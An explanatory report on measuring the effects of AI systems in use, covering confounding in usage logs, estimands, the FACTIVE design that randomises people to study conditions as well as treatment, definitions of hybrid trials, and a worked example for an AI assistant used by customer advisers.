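# Combining randomised and real-world data to measure the effects of AI systems in use

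## What it means to measure the effect of an AI system in use

The effect of an AI system in use is the difference between what happens with the system and what would have happened to the same people or tasks without it. Statisticians call this a treatment effect. The term comes from medicine, but the treatment can be anything a person can receive or go without, such as a drug, a training course or a chatbot. If a hospital gives its doctors an AI scribe (software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note), any time the scribe saves them is a treatment effect.

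Randomised trials and usage logs both provide evidence on such questions. In a randomised trial, researchers assign the system to people at random. A deployed system's usage log records who used it, when and how, with no random assignment. Developers hold very large logs of ordinary use. Trials are few and mostly small, and researchers often run them under conditions that no ordinary user would meet.

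### Treatment effects and random assignment

Every person has two possible outcomes, Y(1) with the system and Y(0) without it. The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody can observe directly because only one of the two outcomes happens. Hernán and Robins (2019), in the widely used textbook *Causal Inference*, conclude that individual effects generally cannot be determined and that researchers have to measure the average effect in a group instead.

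Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone could see both outcomes for eight doctors.

| Doctor | Minutes per note without the scribe | Minutes per note with the scribe | Effect | Chooses to use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | +1 | Yes |
| B | 5 | 5 | 0 | Yes |
| C | 5 | 7 | +2 | Yes |
| D | 6 | 7 | +1 | Yes |
| E | 9 | 10 | +1 | No |
| F | 10 | 10 | 0 | No |
| G | 10 | 12 | +2 | No |
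| H | 11 | 12 | +1 | No |

Across all eight doctors, a note takes an average of 7.5 minutes without the scribe and 8.5 with it, so the scribe adds a minute per note. A real analyst sees only one of these two times for each doctor. The four who chose the scribe average 6 minutes and the four who did not average 10, so comparing the two groups wrongly suggests that the scribe saves 4 minutes.

Without the scribe, the four users would have averaged 5 minutes and the non-users 10, a gap of −5 that the software did not cause. Adding the true effect on the users, +1, gives the −4 that the analyst sees. This is confounding, in which a difference between users and non-users also affects the outcome and so distorts the comparison. In the table, the difference is that the doctors who took up the scribe were already quicker.

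Confounding can also make a useful treatment look harmful. Hernán and Robins imagine doctors who prescribe aspirin mainly to patients at high risk of a fatal heart attack or stroke. In their example, aspirin halves the risk of death, yet the patients who take it die one and a half times as often as those who do not.

Now suppose we choose at random which four of the eight doctors get the scribe. There are 70 possible choices, and the average difference between the two groups across all of them is exactly +1, the true effect, because a doctor's speed no longer affects who gets the scribe. Hernán and Robins call such groups exchangeable, meaning that we would expect the same result if the two groups had swapped treatments.

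Randomisation gives the right answer only on average across the 70 possible draws. One draw gives the scribe to A, B, C and D and produces −4 again, while the opposite draw produces +6. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) repeats Deaton and Cartwright's warning that randomisation does not guarantee balanced groups in any single trial. It does guarantee that any imbalance is due to chance, and chance imbalances tend to shrink as a trial grows.

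The table also assumes that doctor A's time does not depend on whether doctor B has the scribe, and that there is only one version of the scribe. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI systems. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for trials of this kind, lists threats including control groups who secretly use AI, spillovers between teammates, and developers who update the model during the study. Researchers can address these threats mainly through study design, by keeping to one model version, checking what people in each group actually use, and randomising whole teams where colleagues influence one another.

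### Bias, standard error and the estimand

An estimate can differ from the true effect because of bias or random error. Bias is the error that would remain even with unlimited data. The standard error is the typical size of the random error, which shrinks as the sample grows.

A randomised trial on the eight doctors would be unbiased, but its standard error would be about 2 minutes, twice the size of the effect, so the result would be close to useless. With 800 doctors and the same mix of speeds, the standard error would fall to about 0.2 minutes, which is small enough to measure the effect. The comparison of users with non-users also becomes more precise with more doctors, but it settles on the wrong value, −4 minutes, and even a log of eight million doctors would not correct it.

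Researchers usually report random error as a 95% confidence interval, which extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. If they repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect, provided the study had no bias. The interval does not account for confounding, so a narrow interval can make a biased estimate look more reliable than it is.

*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) describes a randomised trial of two commercial AI scribes among 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles. One scribe, Nabla, cut the time physicians spent in each note by 9.5% (confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). The other, DAX, cut it by an estimated 1.7%, with an interval from a 9.4% cut to a 5.9% increase. The DAX data fit a saving of 9% as well as no saving, so the trial does not prove that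 the scribe has no effect. The standard error was nearly four percentage points, even with about 24,000 consultations in each group.

Physicians in that trial used the scribes in only about 30–34% of visits, and roughly 15% of those who had one never used it. The 9.5% is therefore the effect of giving a physician access to Nabla. The effect in visits where the scribe was running would be around three times as large if access changed nothing in the other visits. A hospital deciding whether to buy licences probably needs the effect of access, whereas a doctor deciding whether to switch the scribe on needs the effect in visits where it runs.

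A study's estimand is the exact quantity it aims to estimate. ICH, the international body through which drug regulators and companies agree common rules, published the standard guidance in its *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019). The addendum requires researchers to define the estimand before they design the trial. They have to state the treatment and what they compare it with, the population, the outcome, the summary figure that will compare the groups, and how they will handle events such as a patient stopping the treatment.

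Defining the estimand (the exact effect to be measured) for an AI system means naming the model version, the alternative (no AI at all, or whatever people normally use), the users, the outcome and the time of measurement. The choice of outcome and time can determine whether the effect is positive or negative. Mukundan and colleagues cite a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students. Access to a plain GPT-4 interface raised the students' scores during practice, but once the researchers removed it, those students did worse than students who had never had it. Both results are correct answers to whether the chatbot helps with mathematics, but they apply to different estimands.

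### Internal and external validity

A result has internal validity when it is right about the effect on the people who took part. It has external validity when it also holds for other people, tasks and settings. Randomisation helps a good deal with internal validity but very little with external validity.

Lobentanzer compares two trials of AI coding tools that had opposite results. The evaluation group METR studied 16 experienced programmers working on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and found that AI tools made them 19% slower. In an earlier trial, freelancers who all wrote the same small web server finished 56% faster with GitHub Copilot. Both results can be correct for the people studied. Lobentanzer attributes the difference mainly to the tasks, since the web server was self-contained and the tasks in METR's trial involved a lot of context that the tools lacked. Much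 stronger tools have since replaced those used in both trials, which is another reason not to apply either figure to a workplace today.

Improving one kind of validity can also weaken the other. Researchers who choose their participants carefully, train them, and make sure they use the system as intended will get a cleaner comparison, but under conditions less like ordinary life. Similarly, ICH notes that a drug trial's external validity is at risk if staff keep patients on a treatment by taking steps that no clinic would take.

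### What logs, benchmark scores and user numbers leave out

A usage log typically contains account details, times, prompts and responses, and perhaps whether the user accepted a suggestion or gave it a thumbs-up. In the table of eight doctors, it fills in at most the "with" column for A, B, C and D, leaving their "without" column empty. Doctors E to H are missing unless someone adds records from elsewhere. A log also does not normally include why a person used the system, which an analyst would need to know to deal with confounding.

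Logs are a kind of observational data, meaning that people, clinicians or firms chose for themselves whether to use the system. Effects estimated from logs can be wrong for several reasons, one of which is confounding. For example, a firm may see its staff improve as they take up an AI tool, but *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists explanations other than the tool itself: more motivated staff may adopt it first, or management may have reorganised the work at the same time.

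The data may also lack the outcome of interest. A scribe's log, for example, records the length of the note but not whether the patient recovered. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) observes that evaluators of machine-learning systems often choose an outcome because a digital platform already records it, and asks them to explain how it relates to people's welfare. Choosing outcomes this way reverses the order ICH insists on, which is to settle the question before turning to the data.

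Asking users whether an AI system helped them is not a substitute for measuring its effect. In a study of 252 physicians that Lobentanzer reviews, 86.5% believed that an AI scribe had cut their documentation time, but this belief had no overall association with the measured change in that time.

A benchmark score is even further from measuring an effect, because it describes a model's answers to a fixed set of questions, with no user and nothing to compare against. Mukundan and colleagues summarise an experiment by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios, some with a language model and some with their usual resources. The models did well when the researchers tested them alone, but people who had a model's help identified the relevant conditions less accurately than those who did not. Users left out information, models misinterpreted what users wrote, and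 users did not always follow good advice, problems that a test of the model alone could not have revealed.

Wide adoption is also a poor guide to an AI system's effect. Hospitals across the United States adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer had reported accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Lobentanzer reports that outside researchers measured 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays, and that the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis at a working alert threshold. Even an accuracy of 0.83 would not have shown that the model saves lives, because an accurate warning saves a life only if someone acts on it and would not have acted otherwise.

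### How much outcome evidence exists

Few AI medical devices are known to have been evaluated on patient outcomes, even though medicine has the strongest tradition of randomised trials of any field that uses AI. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) covers every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 could be linked to a registered trial, 12 had results on the public trial registry, and 3 had been evaluated on patient-centred outcomes, such as death, serious illness or the ability to carry on daily life.

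The 34 trials are weaker evidence than they may seem. In 28 of them, the main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another proxy for patients' health. Although registered as trials, most (62%) were observational and involved no random assignment. Twenty-five enrolled 500 people or fewer. External validity was also weak. For instance, 42% of the trials of heart devices excluded pregnant women, though doctors may well use the devices on them.

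The true figures are probably somewhat higher than this count. Abulibdeh and colleagues found the trials through links on the FDA's own summary pages, some of which they could not read in full, and they did not search systematically for unregistered studies. Companies may also hold unpublished results. Still, it would take a great many missing trials to change the overall conclusion. The count also has no comparison group of devices without AI, so it cannot show that AI devices have less trial evidence than medical devices in general. Most of the AI devices counted reached the market by a route that requires only "substantial equivalence" to an existing product, and that route long predates the current wave of AI.

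The list of FDA-approved, AI-based medical devices had grown to about 1,600 by September 2026, according to Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Abulibdeh and colleagues want trials with at least 2,000 participants once a device is on sale, but they concede that software changes so fast that the version being tested may be obsolete by the time a trial ends. Logs arrive every day at almost no cost, so it is tempting to use them instead of trials.

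Two questions follow. The first is whether a single protocol can measure an AI system's effect both under controlled conditions and under conditions close to ordinary use. FACTIVE, a 2022 proposal from medicine, is designed to do this for treatments by randomising people to study conditions as well as to treatment. The second question is when, if ever, an evaluator can add usage logs to a randomised estimate without bringing back the bias that randomisation was meant to remove.

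## A trial that randomises people to study conditions as well as to treatment

A drug company usually studies a new drug under controlled conditions first and in ordinary use several years later. Its main trials, called Phase 3, have to convince a regulator that the drug works and is safe. After authorisation, a health technology assessment body (which advises a country's health system on whether a treatment is worth its price) wants to know what the drug will do for patients in that country's clinics, compared with what they take now. Much of the evidence on this comes from studies, often observational, that begin after the drug goes on sale.

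Suppose the Phase 3 trial finds that the drug helps an extra 10 patients in every hundred, and a study of ordinary use three years later finds an extra 4. The drug may work less well in the older and sicker patients whom the trial excluded. Patients may take it less regularly without a trial nurse checking. Or standard care may have improved, so the drug adds less. *Generating the right evidence at the right time* (Dunger-Baldauf, Hemmings and colleagues, 2022) lists these and other possible reasons, including a different control treatment and a different way of measuring the outcome. If the later study was observational, confounding could also explain the difference. Because the two studies ran independently, nobody can be certain which reason is right.

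FACTIVE (Flexible Augmented Clinical Trial for Improved eVidencE generation) is a proposal to run both studies at once, under one protocol. Six people wrote the paper, including staff of the drug company Novartis and of the Norwegian Medicines Agency.

### How the two randomisations work

The protocol recruits from all the patients doctors would expect to treat once the drug is on sale, except those for whom it could be unsafe. Some meet the entry criteria of the core trial, the conventional Phase 3 trial at the centre of the protocol. The others belong to the broader population, people who will use the drug but do not meet those criteria.

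The design first randomly assigns each person to either the strict conditions of the core trial or everyday conditions, which the paper calls "close-to-real-world". It then randomly assigns them to the drug or the control (a placebo or standard care). This produces four groups, and the two groups under each set of conditions form a randomised trial.

| | Controlled conditions | Everyday conditions |
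|---|---|---|
| Meets the core trial's entry criteria | Part A (the core trial) | Part B |
| Broader population | Part B | Part B |

Part A is an ordinary Phase 3 trial. Part B is the rest of the study, including one group of people who are ineligible for Part A but are studied under its strict conditions.

Study conditions are the ways a study treats its participants, such as how often they come in for visits, how staff give them the drug and how closely anyone monitors them. They don't include the participants' own characteristics. *A dynamic application of PRECIS-2 to evaluate implementation* describes conditions in more detail for a nursing home trial, using a tool that rates how close a trial comes to usual practice. At the end of the scale closest to usual practice, the homes supply their own staff and training, staff have some freedom in how they deliver the programme, and the researchers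 add no monitoring to improve compliance.

The regulator's evidence on whether the drug works comes from Part A alone. The company designs and analyses this core trial as it would have done without Part B, so results from the broader population cannot lower the core trial's estimate or make up for its failure. The two parts are separate only in the analysis. Regulators and assessment bodies would both see all the results, and Dunger-Baldauf and colleagues leave each body to decide how much weight to give the everyday evidence.

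A company doesn't need to fill all four groups. If the core trial excludes almost no one, a broader population isn't worth studying separately, and if its conditions already resemble ordinary care, an everyday group adds little. Part B can also address a single uncertainty. In the paper's example, recommendations differ between countries on which background therapy patients should already be taking. The core trial uses one, and Part B tests the new drug on top of several, keeping the patients and conditions otherwise similar.

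Whether the broader population needs its own evidence depends on why the core trial excludes people. If a trial leaves out patients with poor kidney function because nobody yet knows how the drug will build up in their blood, the company needs more evidence before doctors can treat them with it. Leaving out patients who cannot take the comparison drug may not matter, as long as the reason they cannot take it does not affect how the new drug works.

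Some trials recruit people who are getting worse quickly, to get results sooner. The relative effect may well carry over to milder cases, but the absolute benefit will be smaller. A drug that halves the risk of a heart attack prevents 10 heart attacks per 100 people if their risk is 20%, but only 2 if their risk is 4%.

### Estimands and a worked example

The paper's supplement defines the estimands with a few symbols. Y is the outcome. T is 1 for people who get the drug and 0 for people who get the control. P is 1 under controlled conditions and 0 under everyday conditions. X stands for a person's characteristics, C for the characteristics that meet the core trial's entry criteria and C′ for all others, so X ∈ C means that the person is eligible. E[Y | …] is the average outcome among people who fit the description after the bar. The treatment effect in any circumstances A is then

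Δ(A) = E[Y | T = 1, A] − E[Y | T = 0, A],

which is the average outcome with the drug minus the average outcome without it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the outcome is recovery and that the drug raises the recovery rate by these amounts, in percentage points:

| | Controlled conditions | Everyday conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible for the core trial | 10 | 6 |
| Broader population | 8 | 2 |

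Suppose also that 40% of the people who will use the drug once it is on sale are eligible for the core trial. A conventional trial would measure only the 10. The full design can estimate the following.

| Symbol | Meaning | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | Effect in the core trial | Δ(X ∈ C, P = 1) | 10 |
| θ₇ | Effect on ineligible people under controlled conditions | Δ(X ∈ C′, P = 1) | 8 |
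| θ̃₁ | Effect on all future users under controlled conditions | Δ(P = 1) | 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 8 = 8.8 |
| θ₈ | Effect on all future users under everyday conditions | Δ(P = 0) | 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.6 |
| θ₃ | Difference between the effects under the two sets of conditions | Δ(P = 1) − Δ(P = 0) | 8.8 − 3.6 = 5.2 |

The effects on all future users are weighted averages, and researchers have to choose the weights. If three quarters of the people in the everyday groups were eligible, a plain average over those groups would give 5 points instead of 3.6. The paper therefore recommends that researchers agree the proportions in advance, for example by matching them to how common each kind of patient is.

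An average benefit can also hide harm to some people. *Challenges and Potential Solutions to Advance Global Cancer Drug Development* (Glasmacher, Lyerly and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that added irinotecan to chemotherapy for advanced bowel cancer. The first results showed an overall survival benefit, but most of the patients were men, and the treatment shortened women's survival.

The supplement has four more estimands, θ₂, θ₄, θ₅ and θ₆, which compare only people who got the drug. They could be useful if there is no control group under everyday conditions, but they need careful reading. For example, among eligible people on the drug, θ₅ is the outcome under controlled conditions minus the outcome under everyday conditions. People were randomised to the conditions, so this difference is an effect of the conditions.

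By contrast, θ₄ compares eligible with ineligible people on the drug, and eligibility was not randomised. If the ineligible people are sicker, a smaller share of them will recover whatever they take. θ₄ would then differ from zero even if the drug had no effect, although the supplement labels it a "heterogeneous treatment effect".

Researchers can estimate all these quantities from one regression if it lets the treatment effect vary between the four groups. In the example, the effect is 2 points, plus 4 if the person is eligible, plus 6 if the conditions are controlled, minus 2 if both are true.

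### Why the effect shrinks in everyday use

In the example, the drug's effect falls from 10 points in the core trial to 3.6 in everyday use, a gap of 6.4. There are two ways to split this gap into a part due to the population and a part due to the conditions.

Suppose we widen the population first and keep the conditions controlled. The effect falls from 10 to 8.8, so the population accounts for 1.2 points. Loosening the conditions then lowers it to 3.6, so the conditions account for 5.2 points.

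Now suppose we loosen the conditions first, for eligible people only. The effect falls from 10 to 6, so the conditions account for 4 points. Widening the population then lowers it from 6 to 3.6, so the population accounts for 2.4.

Both calculations are correct. They differ because loosening the conditions reduces the effect more in the broader population (6 points) than among eligible people (4 points). If it reduced the effect by 4 points in both groups, the everyday effect in the broader population would be 4 instead of 2, the total gap would be 5.2, and the split would be 1.2 for the population and 4 for the conditions in either order.

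A statement such as "study conditions explain most of the gap" is therefore incomplete without the order. In this example, the conditions explain 81% of the gap in one order and 63% in the other. FACTIVE's θ₃ is the 5.2, because θ₃ compares the two sets of conditions across all future users.

Which figure to use depends on the decision. A health system that could give every patient the core trial's level of attention would raise the drug's effect from 3.6 to 8.8, a gain of 5.2. One that kept ordinary care and restricted the drug to eligible patients would raise the average effect among those treated from 3.6 to 6, a gain of 2.4. Doing both would gain 6.4, less than the 7.6 obtained by adding the two gains, because the restriction leaves out the patients who benefit most from closer attention.

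This is also why the design puts ineligible people under controlled conditions. Without that group, researchers would know the 10, the 6 and the 2 but not the 8. They could work out how much looser conditions reduce the effect for eligible people, but not for ineligible people.

The design randomises visits, monitoring and ways of giving the drug together, so it does not show which of these conditions matter. The broader population may also differ from eligible people in age, other illnesses and much else, and the design does not show which of these differences weakens the drug's effect. To find out, a company has to vary one thing at a time, as in the example of background therapies.

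### Why this is not a way of using observational data

In all four groups, chance decides who gets the drug. Suppose doctors decided instead in the group from the broader population under everyday conditions, and tended to pick patients who were already 5 points more likely to recover. The drug would appear to raise recovery in that group by 7 points instead of 2. The estimated everyday effect would be 6.6 points instead of 3.6, and the gap between the core trial and everyday use would appear to shrink by nearly half.

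FACTIVE thus replaces observational data with randomised data from looser conditions. It does not justify pooling, which uses observational and randomised data together to estimate the treatment effect. Dunger-Baldauf and colleagues warn that analysing a trial jointly with later observational studies requires assumptions about confounders that cannot be tested with the data.

Researchers could also use outside data with the FACTIVE design. A company could match Part B's entry criteria and conditions to an existing data source so that researchers can combine the two. If Parts A and B use different control treatments, researchers could connect them through other studies that have compared those controls, though this loses some of the design's benefits. Such analyses need further assumptions, which the randomisation in FACTIVE does not guarantee.

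The everyday groups also only approximate ordinary use, because everyone in them has agreed to join a study and be assigned a treatment at random. Even trials designed to resemble ordinary care closely tend to bring in extra help. In *Patient and healthcare professional experiences of the Salford Lung Studies*, doctors and other staff who had worked on such trials said they would probably take part in another if they had support from research nurses, which most clinics do not have.

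### Sample size, timing and misuse

Finding out whether a treatment effect differs between two sets of conditions takes far more people than measuring the effect itself. If a trial has N people and half of them get the drug, the standard error of the estimated treatment effect is 2σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome (how much it varies from person to person).

If the trial divides the same people equally between controlled and everyday conditions, each half contains N/2 people. The standard error of the effect within each half is then 2σ/√(N/2), about 1.4 times that of the overall effect. Subtracting one effect from the other combines their random errors and multiplies the standard error by about 1.4 again, to 4σ/√N, twice that of the overall effect. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, estimating the difference as precisely as the overall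 effect takes four times as many people.

Brookes, Whitely and colleagues (2004) give the same factor of four in *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials*. They found that a trial with an 80% chance of detecting its overall effect has only a 29% chance of detecting a difference between effects that is as large as the overall effect. Differences between effects are often smaller than the effects themselves, which raises the required sample size further. For a difference half the size of the main effect, the factor is 16, the figure in the title of *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023).

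In the worked example, suppose that about half of all patients recover and that the researchers accept the usual 5% false positive rate (how often a method reports an effect when there is none). A core trial of about 780 people would have an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point effect. For the same chance of detecting that the effect on eligible people is 4 points smaller under everyday conditions, the researchers would need about 19,600 eligible people, 25 times as many. Detecting the everyday effect of 3.6 points on its own would take about 6,000 people.

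Dunger-Baldauf and colleagues suggest making Part B large enough to compare drug with control under everyday conditions, or to give reasonably precise estimates without insisting on statistical significance, rather than asking companies to pay for the full comparison. This is sensible, but it makes the design much less able to explain a gap between the core trial's result and the result in everyday use. With 2,000 eligible people split equally between the two sets of conditions, the 95% confidence interval for that 4-point difference would run from roughly −5 to 13. A trial of realistic size would probably give a fair idea of how well the drug works in ordinary use, but only a hint of why the core trial's result was different.

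Timing is another difficulty. Part B gives an unapproved drug to frailer people under lighter supervision, so a company may want to see early safety results from Part A before opening Part B. Waiting shortens the period in which both parts recruit and collect data. If Part A has finished recruiting by the time Part B opens, nobody could have been randomised between the two, and a change in standard care could again explain any difference between them. If Part B opens halfway through, only people who joined from then on belong in a strictly randomised comparison, so the comparison most important to the design has a smaller sample.

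The design could also make core trials worse. A company that can point to Part B may feel free to restrict the core trial to the patients most likely to respond and to supervise them even more closely. Dunger-Baldauf and colleagues say that companies should not do this, and that regulators and assessment bodies should not treat the extra evidence as a reason to demand more. Nothing in the design prevents either. A regulator could compare the core trial's entry criteria with those of earlier trials of similar drugs, which would at least reveal a sudden narrowing.

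### Whether anyone has used it

No published trial appears to have used FACTIVE. The 2022 paper contains no trial data or simulations, and it predicts that some of the parties involved will be slow to accept the idea. Four years later, Glasmacher and colleagues, who include the FACTIVE author Anja Schiel, still described "mixed trial designs" only as a possible approach when a classic trial is not feasible.

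The more recent *Towards Regulatory-Confirmed Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Klein, Hüyük and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method with a similar aim. It starts with a standard randomised trial, followed by an adaptive stage that selects which patients to recruit and which treatment to give them. The researchers tested it on synthetic data and on real data with simulated elements. Because the two stages run one after the other, the method does not compare conditions concurrently, which is FACTIVE's main purpose.

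FACTIVE uses standard statistics, and its estimates would very likely be unbiased if a trial followed the protocol. But nobody knows whether companies would pay for Part B, whether ethics committees would allow it before approval, or whether one clinic can keep two sets of conditions apart. A nurse who sees patients from both may watch all of them closely.

### Pragmatic trials and other designs called hybrid

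The everyday groups in FACTIVE amount to a pragmatic trial, a much older kind of study. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) traces the idea to Schwartz and Lellouch, who in 1967 distinguished trials of whether a treatment can work under ideal conditions from trials of whether it works in ordinary practice. A pragmatic trial assigns the treatment at random but otherwise studies ordinary patients and clinicians with their usual habits. FACTIVE adds a core trial, random assignment between the two trials, and the group of ineligible people under controlled conditions.

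"Hybrid trial" is a much less settled term. The design most like FACTIVE comes from *The mixed randomized trial* (2016), which also randomises in two stages. Researchers first randomly assign each person to a conventional trial, a pragmatic trial or an observational arm, perhaps in the ratio 1:3:4. They then randomise treatment within the two trials, while doctors and patients choose it in the observational arm. Because people are assigned to the arms at random, the arms should contain similar people, and researchers can check how much the observational comparison differs from the randomised ones.

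The mixed randomised trial then pools the data from all three arms to support the drug's approval, with a statistical adjustment for a higher or lower average outcome in the observational arm. The adjustment does not correct for sicker patients within that arm choosing one treatment over another, and the paper acknowledges that this bias remains. FACTIVE has no observational arm, so it does not have this problem.

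*Hybrid clinical trials to generate real-world evidence* (Zhu, Sridhar and colleagues, 2019) defines a hybrid trial as one that randomises people in the usual way and then collects some of their outcomes from routine records. In the Swedish TASTE trial, for example, researchers randomised heart attack patients and followed them through a national registry. Confusingly, the paper also describes pragmatic trials as generally not randomised, which contradicts the usual definition.

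The UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, uses "hybrid" in much the same way in its guideline on randomised trials using real-world data, updated in July 2025. The term there means a randomised trial in which researchers take some data from routine sources and collect the rest specifically for the trial. The MHRA generally gives hybrid trials the same weight as traditional ones if they are well designed and their data are good.

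The condition about the data matters because routine records can miss many events. The guideline cites a comparison of UK records in which general practice records, hospital admissions data and a disease registry each missed 25–50% of heart attacks. Routine records may also lack a measurement at the time the estimand requires. To measure a drug's effect on blood pressure after six months, for example, researchers cannot rely on a reading from whenever the patient last saw a doctor and have to schedule their own.

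Other statisticians use "hybrid" for a randomised trial that adds external controls, people outside the trial who did not receive the treatment. Dang, Fong and colleagues (2023), in *Case study of semaglutide and cardiovascular outcomes*, use it this way and warn that the 95% confidence intervals from such a study may contain the true effect less than 95% of the time. Qiu, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Considerations for the Integration of Clinical Trials and Real-World Data*, use the word more broadly for trials combined with outside data. They note that the comparison within the trial remains randomised and can be used to check the rest.

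| Design | Does chance decide everyone's treatment? | Does chance decide the conditions? | Do observational data enter the effect estimate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTIVE | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pragmatic trial | Yes | No | No |
| Mixed randomised trial | Not in the observational arm | Yes | Yes |
| Randomised trial with outcomes from routine records | Yes | No | No |
| Randomised trial with external controls | Only for people inside the trial | No | Yes |

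"Hybrid" has a different meaning in "hybrid effectiveness-implementation" trials, where researchers study both whether a programme works and how well organisations take it up. *Study protocol for the randomized controlled trial of EMBOLDEN* describes one such trial, of a programme to help older adults stay mobile.

These differences matter when someone cites a regulator's approval of hybrid trials. The MHRA's guideline explicitly excludes observational studies and trials that use real-world data as a control arm. A company that wants to add external controls to its trial therefore cannot rely on the guideline, even though the company would call its design hybrid and the MHRA would use the same word for the designs the guideline covers.

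## Applying the design to an AI system, and who can randomise what

Suppose an energy supplier wants to know whether an AI assistant helps its customer advisers. The assistant follows each enquiry, searches the company's policies and drafts a reply, which the adviser can edit or ignore. The company has 1,200 advisers in 120 teams of ten. All figures in this example are invented. A FACTIVE-style protocol for this company could look like this.

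| Part of the design | In this protocol |
|---|---|
| Treatment | Access to the assistant: one fixed version in winter, then one update for every team on the same day in spring |
| Control | The tools advisers use now |
| Controlled conditions | A coach in every team, a half-day refresher on company policy, and checks on the use of other AI tools |
| Everyday conditions | An email, an optional video and the normal workload |
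| Meets the core trial's entry criteria | 80 established teams that handle billing |
| Broader population | 40 teams that handle complaints or include trainees |
| Outcome | Share of enquiries resolved, meaning that the customer does not get in touch again about the same problem within 14 days |
| Follow-up | Six months |

### Treatment, control, conditions and outcome

The treatment includes more than the model. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026), which concerns AI systems that analyse data, defines a version as one fixed configuration of the model, its settings, its instructions and its tools. Changing any of these makes a new version, even if the provider updates the model under the same name. For an assistant that people work with, the definition should also include the interface, because advisers may use a draft that appears in the reply box but ignore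 the same draft in a separate window.

The measured effect depends on the choice of control. Suppose that in winter advisers resolve 67% of enquiries with no AI, 70% with the tools they use now (which for some include a public chatbot) and 72% with the assistant. The assistant's effect is 5 percentage points against no AI and 2 percentage points against current practice. The company needs the comparison with current practice to decide whether to buy the assistant, while someone studying what AI has done to customer service needs the comparison with no AI.

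The old version of a system can also serve as the control. *Cyborg evals* proposes comparing people who use the current generation of AI with people who use the next one, partly because many people now decline to work without AI. This measures what an upgrade adds, but it can't show whether the upgraded system is better than no AI. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* treats the comparison with no AI as the one that captures AI's actual effect on productivity.

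*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter control, in which the control group uses the same interface with the AI features switched off, so that the benefits of a better screen layout aren't attributed to the AI. That control suits a study of the model, but the energy supplier is buying the whole product, including the layout, so its current tools are a better control. It should use them under both sets of conditions. Otherwise, part of any difference between the two results would come from using different controls.

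Both the assistant teams and the control teams have to work under their assigned conditions. If only the assistant teams had a coach, the trial would also measure the coach's effect. Training on the assistant itself is different because it would be pointless for control teams. If assistant teams get an extra hour of it under controlled conditions, the effect measured under those conditions is that of the assistant plus an hour's training, and the protocol should describe it that way.

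In a drug trial, researchers usually measure the health of the person who takes the drug. Here advisers receive the assistant, but customers experience the outcome. The company therefore has to take the outcome from its contact records, which cover every team, unlike the assistant's usage log.

Fourteen days is long enough to detect a wrong answer that makes the customer return, while six months of follow-up gives the novelty time to wear off. The guidelines also recommend deciding in advance which harms to look for, such as lost skills and over-reliance, and measuring them the same way in both groups.

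### When the model changes during the trial

A drug stays the same throughout its trial, but a provider may update an AI assistant every few weeks. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who have experience of running studies of AI systems, and sorts the difficulties they described into nine kinds. It rates only one kind, changes to the system, as native to language models, with little or no precedent in earlier trials.

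One remedy is to use the same version throughout the trial. The result then applies to a specific version, and other researchers can repeat the trial if the provider keeps that version available. But the provider may have withdrawn it by the time anyone reads the result.

The alternative is to define the treatment as the service, including any updates made during the trial. The estimand is then the average effect of the versions that ran in that time. This is closer to what a company gets when it buys a subscription, but nobody can repeat the trial exactly, and the average may not describe any one version well.

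When a service changes over time, the analysis must compare teams with and without the assistant within the same calendar period. Suppose the assistant raises the share of enquiries resolved by 2 percentage points in winter and, after an update, by 6 in spring. The company also raises its prices in spring, and harder enquiries lower the share from 70% to 60% in teams without the assistant. The company gives access to 24 randomly chosen teams in winter and to 96 in spring.

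| | Teams with the assistant | Teams without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 72% (24 teams) | 70% (96 teams) | +2 |
| Spring | 66% (96 teams) | 60% (24 teams) | +6 |
| Both seasons together | 67.2% | 68% | −0.8 |

The assistant helped in both seasons, but it looks slightly harmful in the combined figures because most of the results with the assistant come from the bad season. Comparing teams within each season and then averaging the differences gives the right answer, +4. Keeping the share of teams on the assistant the same in both seasons would also avoid the problem.

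Under the protocol, all teams switch to a new version on the same day. If teams under everyday conditions got new versions as they came out while teams in the core trial kept the old one, a difference in their results could come from the updates rather than the conditions.

A third approach is to run short trials and repeat them. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) describes educational AI as a "moving intervention" and reports a four-week trial of an AI tutor, Medly, in English secondary schools. The researchers' software randomised individual pupils to Medly or to ordinary revision. Medly pupils scored 2.6 marks higher on a 35-mark science test, a difference of a third of a standard deviation (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.48). The researchers call the result provisional because 31% of the 929 pupils who started never took the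 final test, with more missing from the control group (33%) than from the Medly group (28%).

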